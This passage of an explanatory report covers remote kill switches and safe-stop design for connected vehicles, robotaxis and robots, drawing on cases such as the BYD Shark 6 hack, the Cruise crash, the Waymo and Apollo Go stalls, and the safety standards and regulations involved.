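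BYD objected that the "hacker" had tapped into the wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says ‘Hacker’ Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026). Fortify Labs acknowledges this and says it never set out to test whether an outsider could break in. Its demonstration bypassed BYD's servers and mobile connection completely, so it gives no evidence that a stranger could take over such a truck remotely. It does show how much a person could do after getting in, even with low-level access, although the truck's internal barriers kept the testers away from the cameras. Fortify Labs warns that the same risk exists with manufacturers from every country. It also expects criminals to be interested, since a gang that gained a manufacturer's access could lock vehicles and demand a ransom.

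BYD Australia has confirmed that it will fix the flaw in the touchscreen system with an over-the-air update, according to *BYD Australia Answers Four Corners Shark 6 Hacking Claims* (Zurvas, 2026).

### The harvesters from Melitopol

In the spring of 2022 Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, taking 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million, according to a CNN report in CTV News' *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. Some of the machines went to a nearby village and others more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where satellite trackers showed them near Grozny. There the thieves found they could not start the combine harvesters, because someone had locked them remotely.

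Most of this account comes from a single contact in Melitopol, whom CNN did not name for safety reasons. Some of the stolen machines were made by the Swedish company Väderstad, which supported part of the account by saying that a remote lock had stopped the machines from working, according to DW. The Drive notes that John Deere can control various functions of its machines wirelessly. It is unclear from the reports whether the manufacturer or the dealer sent the command, or how many of the 27 machines it reached.

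The lock prevented anyone from harvesting with the machines when they arrived, but it may not have worked for long. CNN's contact said that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to bypass it, and that they could also sell the machines for parts. People outside the company had already learned to alter John Deere's software, and some American farmers were using pirated Ukrainian versions to get around the company's limits on repairs. Those farmers have their own reason to dislike the lock, because a manufacturer could also use it to disable a harvester whose owner is in a dispute with the company.

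### The Porsches that would not start

In late November 2025, hundreds of Porsche owners in Russia could not start their cars. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) reported sudden engine shutdowns and blocked fuel delivery in Moscow, Krasnodar and other cities. The dealer group Rolf traced the problem to the cars' alarm modules, which had lost their satellite connection. A representative said someone might have done this deliberately, but no evidence of that has emerged.

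Ynetnews' *Hundreds of Porsches disable themselves in Russia after faulty theft alert* gives a more ordinary explanation, that the alarm treated the lost signal as an attempted theft. If so, the satellite link was in effect a keep-alive signal, and its loss wrongly disabled cars across Russia without anyone sending a command. heise online's *Porsche in Russia* describes the cause as still unknown and reports Porsche's statement that it was not responsible for the Russian version of the system and that other markets were unaffected.

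Porsche had suspended its business in Russia in 2022, so the owners could expect little help from the company. Some restarted their cars by resetting or switching off the alarm module, and others by disconnecting the battery for up to ten hours. Rolf removed the module from some cars. An owner whose car won't start can't tell sabotage from a fault by looking at it, and in either case needs a way to restore the car without the manufacturer.

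### UN Regulations 155 and 156

The main international rules on these risks are two United Nations regulations from 2020. In the European Union they have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars, vans, trucks and buses since July 2024. The United States is not a party to the agreement under which they were adopted.

Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity. A manufacturer must assess the risks to its vehicles from design until long after sale, protect against them, watch for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes attacks through the manufacturer's servers and abuse of access by its own staff. Regulation 156 covers software updates. The vehicle must be able to verify that an update is genuine and intact. If the update fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer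 must also prevent anyone from driving the vehicle during the installation if that would be dangerous.

These rules deal with outsiders, rogue employees and accidents. They offer much less protection if the manufacturer itself, or a government with power over it, decides to disable vehicles. A digital signature proves that an update came from the manufacturer but not that it is harmless. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to be able to tell users about an update beforehand, but it gives users no general right to refuse one. The Yutong bus that Ruter tested was new in 2025 and presumably had approval under both regulations, yet its update channel had access to the power supply.

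### Separate networks and local control

Stricter separation of the internal networks would have made the Jeep attack much harder. The radio does not need to send anything to the brakes, so a gateway can block such messages. A gateway helps less against a manufacturer with legitimate access to the battery computer, because it has to let the manufacturer's updates through.

Ruter's remedy is to give the operator control of the connection. Ruter can easily isolate the Yutong bus because only one link connects the bus's critical systems to the outside world. Ruter is also developing firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals, so that its staff can examine an update before it reaches the bus and Yutong can no longer change a bus at will.

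Inspection also has limits, because weaknesses in vehicle software are hard to find, according to Norway's Ministry of Transport. The country's security authority warns that a supplier could hide a back door in a component for later use. Delaying updates to catch harmful ones also delays urgent repairs. Ruter, which compares today's buses to a car from 2016, expects the method to become harder as manufacturers integrate the buses' systems more closely and add driver assistance.

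The Norwegian ministry therefore proposes to spread the risk, whatever the results of the technical work. Under its draft guidance, counties would buy buses from several manufacturers, with a substantial share coming from countries with which Norway cooperates on security. Different models tend to have different weaknesses, so an attacker would find it harder to stop them all. Such a policy can be expensive. Movia estimated in 2025 that choosing European over Chinese electric buses in future tenders would cost 13 to 26 million Danish kroner a year.

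### Removing the SIM card

The simplest measure is to remove the SIM card. In the Yutong bus, this cuts the connection immediately, according to Bus-News, so the manufacturer can no longer send commands over the mobile network. The operator also loses remote diagnostics and over-the-air security fixes, so weaknesses the manufacturer has already fixed in other vehicles remain in the bus until a mechanic installs the update by hand. In a European passenger car, removing the SIM card can disable the automatic emergency call after a crash.

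A vehicle without its SIM card may still connect in other ways. Fortify Labs removed the card from the BYD truck before its tests, then used a mobile hotspot in the cabin to control its own software. An operator must therefore check for Wi-Fi and other radio links. The operator must also find out beforehand how the vehicle reacts to losing contact, because an alarm like the one blamed for immobilising Porsches in Russia might treat the missing signal as a theft and disable the vehicle.

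## Stopping a car that has no driver

A robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself, has no driver to steer it to the roadside. People elsewhere can tell it to stop, but the car's computer usually has to work out where and how.

### The minimal risk condition

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stop that a driverless car aims for. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to robotaxi companies, has written the term into law. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the term as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

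The process begins when the car detects a fault, such as a dead sensor, or meets conditions it was not designed for, such as thick fog. It then looks for a place to stop, signals, changes lanes if necessary and brakes. Like a category 1 or 2 stop, this maneuver uses the machine's own power, but it also requires working steering and a reliable view of the road. If the car's cameras have failed, its best option may be to brake in its lane and switch on the hazard lights.

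Unlike some robots, a stationary car doesn't fall over when it loses power, so most of the danger comes from where it has stopped. California's definition of a minimal risk condition does not require the car to leave traffic, so a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway can meet it, even though another driver may run into the car. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* does require companies to describe how a car with a dangerous fault would stop, including how it would move clear of the traffic lanes "to the extent practicable".

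### Remote assistants, remote drivers and passengers

California's rules distinguish two kinds of remote staff. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and can set it a new goal or tell it to go to a minimal risk condition. Robotaxi companies rely mainly on assistants, partly because remote driving needs a fast and steady video link. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 22 feet during a half-second delay. Delay matters less for an assistant, who might tell the car that a lane is closed while the car itself avoids the cyclist beside it.

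A remote assistant's order to stop goes through the same computer that drives the car, so it cannot replace an independent stop circuit.

Passengers have even less control. California defines a passenger as someone with no role in operating the vehicle. Robotaxis commonly have a button that asks the car to pull over and another that calls the company, but the first works only if the car responds and the second only if someone answers. The DMV requires that remote staff and passengers be able to talk to each other if something goes wrong.

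### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The second car belonged to Cruise, GM's robotaxi company. It braked, struck her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. According to the suspension order the DMV issued later that month, the car moved about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

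The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car's software was designed to move it out of traffic after a side impact. Cruise recalled 950 cars that November and told NHTSA that the software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should stay where it was.

Leaving the traffic lane is usually right after a breakdown, but it can be disastrous when someone is under the car. A remote assistant could have done little to help, because the car covered those 20 feet in a few seconds. The car's own software had to detect that it had not identified what the car hit, and keep the car still until a person had looked.

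The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It found the cars unsafe for public use and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first shown it video that ended at the car's first stop, before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection but had not pointed out the dragging. A regulator can halt a fleet by withdrawing its permit, but it must first learn of the danger, and much of its information comes from the company.

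### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that its plan is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that cars froze mid-ride across the city and that videos showed several in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

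A small shortage of staff can cause long waits. Suppose remote assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and 22 arrive. The queue grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and the next car to request help will wait six minutes. (These numbers are illustrative because Waymo did not publish its own.) Stopped cars also slow the traffic around them, which may lead more cars to request help.

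A car that requests confirmation stays put until a person answers, so the answer works somewhat like a keep-alive signal. This is a sensible precaution when one car in a fleet has a problem, but a power cut can cause hundreds of cars to request confirmation at once, and there are not enough people to answer them all. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when it was starting out, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It is now giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with less hesitation. That should reduce unnecessary stops, but it also means that people will check the cars' decisions less often.

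As the outage continued, city officials urged people to stay off the streets so that emergency crews could get through. Waymo paused its service and directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Waymo said it did this to avoid adding to the congestion or obstructing emergency vehicles.

Getting a stuck fleet moving again can be difficult. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. To clear such a jam, staff may have to move particular cars first, which is hard for a company whose software and remote assistants deal with each car separately.

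### The Wuhan stall of March 2026

A larger failure occurred in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said in a video cited by The Express Tribune (2026) that at least 100 cars had stopped. The police reported no injuries and blamed a system failure.

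Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes videos in which other vehicles had rear-ended stopped robotaxis. One passenger was stranded on an elevated section of a ring road. The doors would open, but the passenger stayed inside because of the fast traffic. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody answered the passenger's calls to customer service. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message that gave a network problem as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system had responded, and a trip of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours.

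Other passengers had different results with the same controls. One pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another said the system repeatedly cut off the SOS calls and they needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, as 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports. A help button may fail when a hundred cars stop at once, even if it works well for one stranded passenger.

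Baidu had still not published the cause by early September. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had probably lost contact with the company's central system. Zhu reasoned that a fault in the driving software was less likely to stop so many at once. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news portal, states as fact that the lost connection triggered a minimal-risk response that stopped the cars where they were. If so, the connection acted as a keep-alive signal for the whole fleet, and its loss caused about a hundred false stops, some on fast roads.

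If a company used a kill switch to stop every robotaxi in its fleet immediately, the cars would stand wherever they happened to be, including on bridges, at junctions and outside fire stations, and an ambulance could get stuck behind them. Ordering the cars to leave traffic and park, as Waymo did during the power cut, is usually better, but they must still be able to receive the order and drive safely. If the driving software itself has become dangerous, every extra minute of driving adds risk, and the company must weigh blocked roads against possible collisions.

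China reacted by suspending new robotaxi licences. According to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), three government agencies had called in officials from cities with robotaxi services. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that the authorities began allowing permits again in July. Apollo Go was back in parts of Wuhan by early August, mainly on suburban roads.

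A final draft of a mandatory national standard, completed in June, addresses the apparent cause. It would require a driverless car to handle a poor connection or the loss of remote help by itself. In California, a company must monitor its link to each car, use a redundant network and describe what the car can do if the link fails, but the rules do not prescribe the car's response.

### California's rules of 2026

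California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls the most comprehensive in the country. The provisions on emergency crews have applied since 1 July 2026 to driverless vehicles weighing less than 10,001 pounds fully loaded, which includes robotaxis but not heavy trucks. The main powers to stop or move vehicles are these:

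| Who acts | What they can do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Police, fire or ambulance crew by telephone | Reach remote staff who know the car's situation | Staff must answer within 30 seconds |
| Crew beside the car | Reach the same staff through a voice device | 30 seconds |
| Remote staff | Immobilise the car, move it as the crew directs or let the crew move it | None given |
| Emergency official, including a dispatcher | Order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area | The company must instruct its fleet within two minutes |
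| DMV, in case of imminent hazard | Restrict, suspend or revoke a permit | Can take effect immediately |
| DMV, on other grounds such as a failure to answer its questions | Suspend or revoke a permit | 30 days' written notice |

Being able to move a driverless car matters as much as being able to immobilise it. Firefighters working next to a robotaxi need it to stay still, but if it is blocking a hydrant, they need it to move out of the way.

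The 30-second limit applies only to answering the call. The officer then has to explain the problem, and the staff have to act. This delay is tolerable when a car is standing in the wrong place, but a car on a freeway at 65 miles per hour travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds. The DMV's announcement lists access to manual overrides among the new requirements, but the regulation requires access only if the car has an override. In that case, police and firefighters must be able to use it to immobilise or move the car, and the company must train them.

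The regulation gives the company two minutes to send out an order to leave an area, which it calls an emergency geofencing message, but it gives the cars no deadline for leaving. A car that is stuck in a jam or has already gone to a minimal risk condition may be unable to comply. The order still works better than a general halt for a fire or a gas leak, because it sends the cars away from the place where emergency vehicles need room.

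An official can send such a message by any common means and identify the place by a street address or junction. This makes the messages easy to send in an emergency, but someone posing as a dispatcher might be able to clear robotaxis from a district, and the company has only two minutes to notice the deception. Companies have 30 business days to set up the arrangements with an official who wants to send messages, which gives both sides time to agree on a way to recognise genuine ones.

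Since 1 July, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The notice doesn't stop the car. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. Companies must also report quarterly on immobilised vehicles, which should give the regulator a better count of cars stranded in traffic.

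Some of these requirements may not survive a legal challenge. The legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that design requirements such as the voice device may intrude on an area that federal law reserves for NHTSA.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo's problems on freeways were mostly failures to stop. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 but suspended them the following May, after cars drove into sections closed for construction. One rider in the San Francisco Bay Area wrote that a Waymo sped past construction trucks and through cones with police in pursuit, leaving the rider feeling "utterly helpless", according to SFist (2026). According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in closed construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area. Freeway rides returned in Phoenix on 29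 July, with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (a "traffic break"). The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the ban covers Waymo's permits for both carrying the public and driverless testing.

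Cones and patrol cars, which signal human drivers to stop, need no radio link, but they stop a driverless car only if it recognises them. If a robotaxi doesn't respond to a patrol officer's signals, the officer has to telephone the company, and the car may be among the road workers by the time a remote assistant understands the problem. The 30-second answer and the two-minute order to the fleet are both too slow for this, so the car has to recognise the closure itself.

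The DMV imposed the ban six days after the Highway 101 incident. California law defines an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue during an investigation, so the regulator can act before it knows the cause. Waymo had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV would then have to hold within 21 days, but the ban would remain in force in the meantime. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must submit data showing how it has fixed the problem.

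Waymo said the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, which California's order did not cover. The DMV's order was much narrower than its 2023 suspension of Cruise. It barred Waymo's cars from freeways, where they had failed, but let them keep running on city streets, so it did not strand a whole fleet in traffic.

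## Bringing a robot to a safe stop

A humanoid robot falls over when it loses power and a drone drops out of the sky, while a robotaxi stays upright on its wheels. A switch that only cuts the power to a humanoid or a drone can injure the people it should protect, so the designer has to work out beforehand how the machine will come to rest.

### When cutting the power does harm

Most industrial robots are arms bolted to a factory floor, and cutting the power to their motors usually makes them safe. Many use a function called Safe Torque Off, which blocks the electrical pulses that make a motor turn. Springs then close the brakes in the joints, which hold the arm in place.

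A humanoid must keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, even while standing still. *Beyond the Collision*, a Machine Design article by Nathan Bivans, argues that cutting the power to a walking humanoid leaves it unable to catch itself or lower itself under control, and that the fall may be more dangerous than the original hazard. Bivans is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells safety equipment for robots. Synapticon's *POSITRON Whitepaper*, which promotes a safety system for humanoids, gives the same warning about machines weighing 70 kilograms or more.

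Both companies have products to sell, but simple physics supports their claims. A 70-kilogram robot walking at 1.5 metres per second has about 80 joules of kinetic energy. If it collapses and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, roughly seven times as much.

A suction gripper on a robot arm drops its load when the vacuum pump stops, and motor-driven fingers can slip open when their motor stops. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), bans falling loads, so designers use springs to keep the fingers closed, or a valve and a small tank to hold the vacuum for a while.

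Brakes can also cause harm when they work as intended, because an arm that has pinned someone against a table will hold them there once its brakes close. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, therefore requires a way to move the arm without motor power, for example by releasing the brakes one joint at a time. Rescuers may need to support the arm first, because it can sag when a brake opens.

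Stopping a robot partway through a task can be dangerous. If an arm stops while pouring molten metal, the ladle stays tilted and the metal keeps flowing. Leaving the motors on doesn't help, because they hold the ladle at that angle.

### Four robots and three stop categories

The three stop categories in IEC 60204-1 have very different effects on different robots. The IEC wrote them for the electrical equipment of machines, so applying them to a drone is only an analogy.

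| Robot | Category 0: power off at once | Category 1: controlled stop, then power off | Category 2: controlled stop, power stays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Brakes close; the gripper may drop its load | Slows along its path, then the brakes close | Holds its position and its load |
| Wheeled robot | Brakes close; a tall load may tip | Slows smoothly and parks | Stands ready to move out of the way |
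| Legged robot | Collapses | Sits or lies down, then switches off | Stands and keeps balancing |
| Drone | Falls | Lands, then stops its rotors | Hovers until the battery runs low |

For a fixed arm, category 1 is usually the gentlest choice, with category 0 as the backup if the controlled stop fails. A wheeled robot can use the same arrangement as long as its brakes close without power. Otherwise it may roll down a ramp after the motors switch off. Like a robotaxi, it can also be a hazard where it stops, for example by blocking a fire exit. Robots that balance on two wheels, like robots with legs, fall over without power.

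A legged robot needs a few seconds to sit down, and its motors, sensors and software must work throughout. A category 2 stop avoids a fall by keeping the motors powered, but anyone standing close is then next to a machine whose joints are still making small corrections. The robot could also still fall if someone knocked it over or its battery ran out.

Mechanical locks are another possibility. According to *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026), ThreeHalves, a four-legged rescue robot that the Californian company Satyress is developing, has fail-safe brakes and pin locks that should immobilise it if a system fails. Satyress also tells people which air reservoirs they can pierce to stop the robot, which gives them a kill switch that needs no radio. Locking a robot's legs keeps them from folding, but the robot can still topple if they lock in mid-stride.

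A drone whose motors stop at a height of 50 metres falls for about 3.2 seconds and hits the ground at roughly 110 kilometres per hour, ignoring air resistance. If it was flying at 10 metres per second, it lands about 32 metres further on. Hovering gives more time to respond, but wind can push the drone away if it loses its position signal. Cutting the motors may still be the best option if a drone is heading for an airport or a crowd. European rules require some classes of drone to have a way of ending the flight that works independently of the autopilot and forces the aircraft down.

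### Approved exit states

People may also want to stop a robot that is working properly, for example because a supervisor has cancelled the job or a work permit has expired. In *Physical AI Safety*, an article in the trade magazine Automation World, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) distinguishes withdrawn authorisation from a fault or a hazard, because an action can be safe but unauthorised.

The article points out that physical actions are not "atomic", a computing term for operations that happen completely or not at all. A database can cancel a half-finished payment and restore the old balance, but a robot that has poured out half a flask of acid cannot undo it. Gill-Lakhowal therefore wants companies to define approved exit states, the conditions in which a robot may end its work after losing permission to continue.

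A laboratory arm might fetch a flask of acid, pour the acid into a tank and put the flask back. If the arm is holding nothing when someone withdraws permission, it can simply stop. If it is carrying the full flask, it should put the flask in the nearest holder before stopping. If it is pouring, it should turn the flask upright and then put it down.

A hazard at the moment of the stop can change what the robot should do. If a person reaches under the flask while the arm is pouring, the arm should still turn the flask upright but should not swing it across the bench to a holder. The EU's regulation allows for such cases by requiring an emergency stop, where necessary, to trigger "safeguard movements" or let someone trigger them.

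A robot moves to its exit state after its permission to act has ended, so someone has to approve that movement in advance. Gill-Lakhowal recommends documenting who approved it, what authority existed throughout the action, and how quickly the withdrawal of permission reaches the actuator. A time limit is also sensible, because a kill switch is of little use if the robot can take indefinitely long to stop.

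Many factories already have some of these exits. The OPC Foundation, an industry body for machine communication, describes PackML as a standard model that represents an automated machine as a set of states with common names. Schneider Electric's *Operation Modes* lists up to 17 states, including Holding, Suspending, Stopping and Aborting. In each of these four, the machine moves to a resting state such as Held or Stopped, and the programmer decides what it does on the way. Gill-Lakhowal advises companies to check how much their existing exits cover. The exits may cover less on a robot with an AI model, because the robot can be in a position that no programmer planned for.

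To test the exits, engineers would withdraw authorisation at random points in the task and compare the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Random timing can reveal problems at moments the engineers may not have thought to test, but it takes many attempts. If a stop goes wrong during only two seconds of a 60-second task, ten random tests have a 29 percent chance of hitting those seconds. Reaching 95 percent takes about 90 tests. Engineers should therefore also test the moments they already suspect, such as the start of the pour.

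### How far a robot travels before it stops

Any moving robot needs room to stop. It continues at full speed until the stop takes effect, and then it slows down:

distance = speed × total delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk, covers 0.45 metres if 0.3 seconds pass between the command and the start of braking. Braking at 1.5 metres per second squared takes another 0.75 metres, so the robot stops after 1.20 metres.

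If the link is dead, the stop command never arrives. A robot that waits one second for a keep-alive signal and then needs 0.1 seconds to react travels 1.65 metres before it begins to brake, and 2.40 metres in all. That is twice as far as before, with the same brakes. Under IEC 62745, manufacturers set the waiting time. Cutting it to half a second would shorten the stopping distance in this example by 0.75 metres but cause more false stops.

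Slowing down helps even more, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They also expect an unloaded humanoid to be able to walk at 1 metre per second or more on flat ground. With the same delays and deceleration as above, the distances are:

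| Speed | Working link | Dead link |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.23 m | 0.63 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.63 m | 1.43 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.20 m | 2.40 m |

These distances count from the moment someone sends the command or the link fails. A supervisor who takes 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and react adds 2.25 metres at the highest speed.

ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective devices, assumes a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. The robot in the example needs 1.3 seconds to stop over a working link, and someone walking towards it covers about 2.1 metres in that time. With the robot's own stopping distance added, the two must be about 3.3 metres apart when the command goes out to avoid a collision, or nearly 5.8 metres if the link fails at that moment. A remote switch is too slow to prevent most collisions at close range, so the robot has to detect people and brake by itself.

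Harder braking shortens the stopping distance but creates other risks. On a wheeled robot, a box 40 centimetres deep with its centre of mass 90 centimetres above the deck begins to tip at a deceleration of about 2.2 metres per second squared. A humanoid has to place its feet ahead of its body to brake, and it may need more than one step.

### The independent stop circuit

All these distances hold only if the robot responds to the stop command. An independent stop circuit makes this more likely by using hardware that the robot's main computer cannot override.

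In a typical design, the emergency stop button, the wireless receiver and the sensors that detect people all connect to a safety controller, a small computer separate from the one that steers the robot. It runs a short, fixed program on two processors that check each other's results. When any of these devices signals a stop, the controller acts on the motors through two separate channels, either of which can cut the power that turns them. Springs close the brakes unless electricity holds them open, so the brakes close without a command if a wire breaks or the battery dies.

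Two channels help only if they fail for different reasons. If each fails once in a thousand attempts, independently of the other, both fail once in a million. But if one failure in fifty has a cause that disables both channels, such as overheating or a shared design error, both fail about once in 50,000 attempts. The controller also compares the channels and blocks a restart if they disagree, so that a fault in one is noticed before the other fails too.

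ISO 13849-1, a standard on safety-related controls, grades such circuits from level a, the lowest, to level e. The grade reflects the probability of a dangerous failure per hour of operation, as Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* explains. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, which is more than a century of continuous operation for one robot. A fleet of 10,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year could have up to 40 such failures annually. A failure does harm only if someone needs the stop before a test reveals the fault. Under the EU's regulation, users must be able to test safety functions where applicable, and manufacturers must supply any special equipment needed for the tests.

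### Keeping the learned model out of the stop circuit

Many new robots use a learned model, a neural network trained on examples, to control their movement. As with any computer that steers a machine, the stop command must not pass through the model. Engineers cannot test the model in every situation it might encounter, so they have no sound basis for estimating how often it would fail to respond to a stop command. An update could also change its behaviour after testing.

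The model can still trigger a stop. For example, a camera system that has learned to recognise people can serve as an additional trigger, provided that it cannot block or cancel a stop triggered by something else.

The EU's Machinery Regulation similarly requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once it has received the command. While learning, a machine must not change its own settings or rules in ways that could be dangerous, and one that changes its own behaviour must keep to its defined task and space. The regulation allows machine learning in safety functions, but an outside body must assess safety components that rely on self-evolving behaviour.

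Independence is much harder to achieve in a humanoid. A simple safety controller can cut the power within milliseconds, but it can't make the robot kneel. A humanoid can sit down safely only if its balance software keeps working for a few more seconds, and that software is fast and complex. China's new standards call for a humanoid to update its information about its body at least 200 times a second and to recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds, according to Beijing Daily.

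Designers can split control of the robot between two programs. The learned model chooses the task and the route, while a separate, simpler program keeps the robot upright and contains a tested routine for kneeling. To stop the robot, the safety controller disconnects the model, gives the balance program a few seconds to lower the robot, and cuts the power when the robot is down or the time runs out. If the balance program has failed as well, the robot will fall, so people need to stay out of its reach.

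Bivans would also add a layer that takes account of the robot's surroundings, so that the robot can slow down, take another route or pause before a full stop becomes necessary. This could prevent many false stops and falls. But the layer can misinterpret the surroundings, and the more a safety system has to interpret before it acts, the harder it is to prove that it will act. The robot should therefore keep a simple stop that works without interpreting the surroundings.

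### Standards for emergency stops and robots

Much of this engineering practice comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 13850, the general standard for emergency stops, requires that the stop override every other function and that its circuit reach at least performance level c. Operators must also be able to tell which machines each button stops.

ISO revised ISO 10218 in 2025, for the first time since 2011. The new edition states more explicitly how reliable each safety function must be, adds cybersecurity requirements, and includes the guidance on people and robots working side by side that ISO had published separately. It still distinguishes an emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which a sensor or other safeguard triggers, for example when someone steps into the robot's area. After a protective stop, the robot may sometimes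 resume automatically once the area is clear.

The United States has adopted the revision as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. The trade group that publishes it, the Association for Advancing Automation, calls it the biggest advance in these requirements in over a decade (OEM Magazine, *New ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*).

None of these standards properly covers walking robots. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of robots that move around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 13482 covers service robots but not industrial workplaces. ISO is also drafting ISO 26058-1 for other mobile robots in industry, but according to ISO's description, the draft excludes balancing robots too.

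ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It will cover industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition fits two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. The standard will not cover drones, robots in homes or public places, or robots that a person steers continuously by remote control.

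In 2026 the text was still a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts comment. It must normally pass at least one more formal vote before publication. The German standards body, DIN, lists the project as *prEN ISO 25785-1*, which shows that Europe plans to adopt it too.

Humanoid makers are helping to write the rules. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) names people from Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics among the leaders of the American delegation. They know the machines best, but they also have an interest in rules their own robots can meet. The article also quotes Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, who said at a trade fair in 2025 that humanoids lacked even the basic "big red button" that stops a robot, and that none could yet safely share a space with people. Wise said mobile robots in warehouses avoid accidents by keeping their distance, whereas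 a humanoid has to touch things to be useful.

The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, probably before the standard is ready. According to a guide described in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), none of five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots had been published as of September. ISO 25785-1 had no publication date, and the new edition of ISO 13482 was awaiting final approval. Manufacturers can still sell humanoids in Europe, but without a matching standard they have to show in some other way that a robot meets the law's safety requirements.

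Which standard applies also depends on the robot's job, according to Le Fil Robotique, so the same humanoid may fall under one standard on a production line and another as a service robot. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, warns that separate standards bodies could produce conflicting requirements. A humanoid that works in both settings could then have to meet two different definitions of a safe stop.

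### China's switch for a robot's emotional mode

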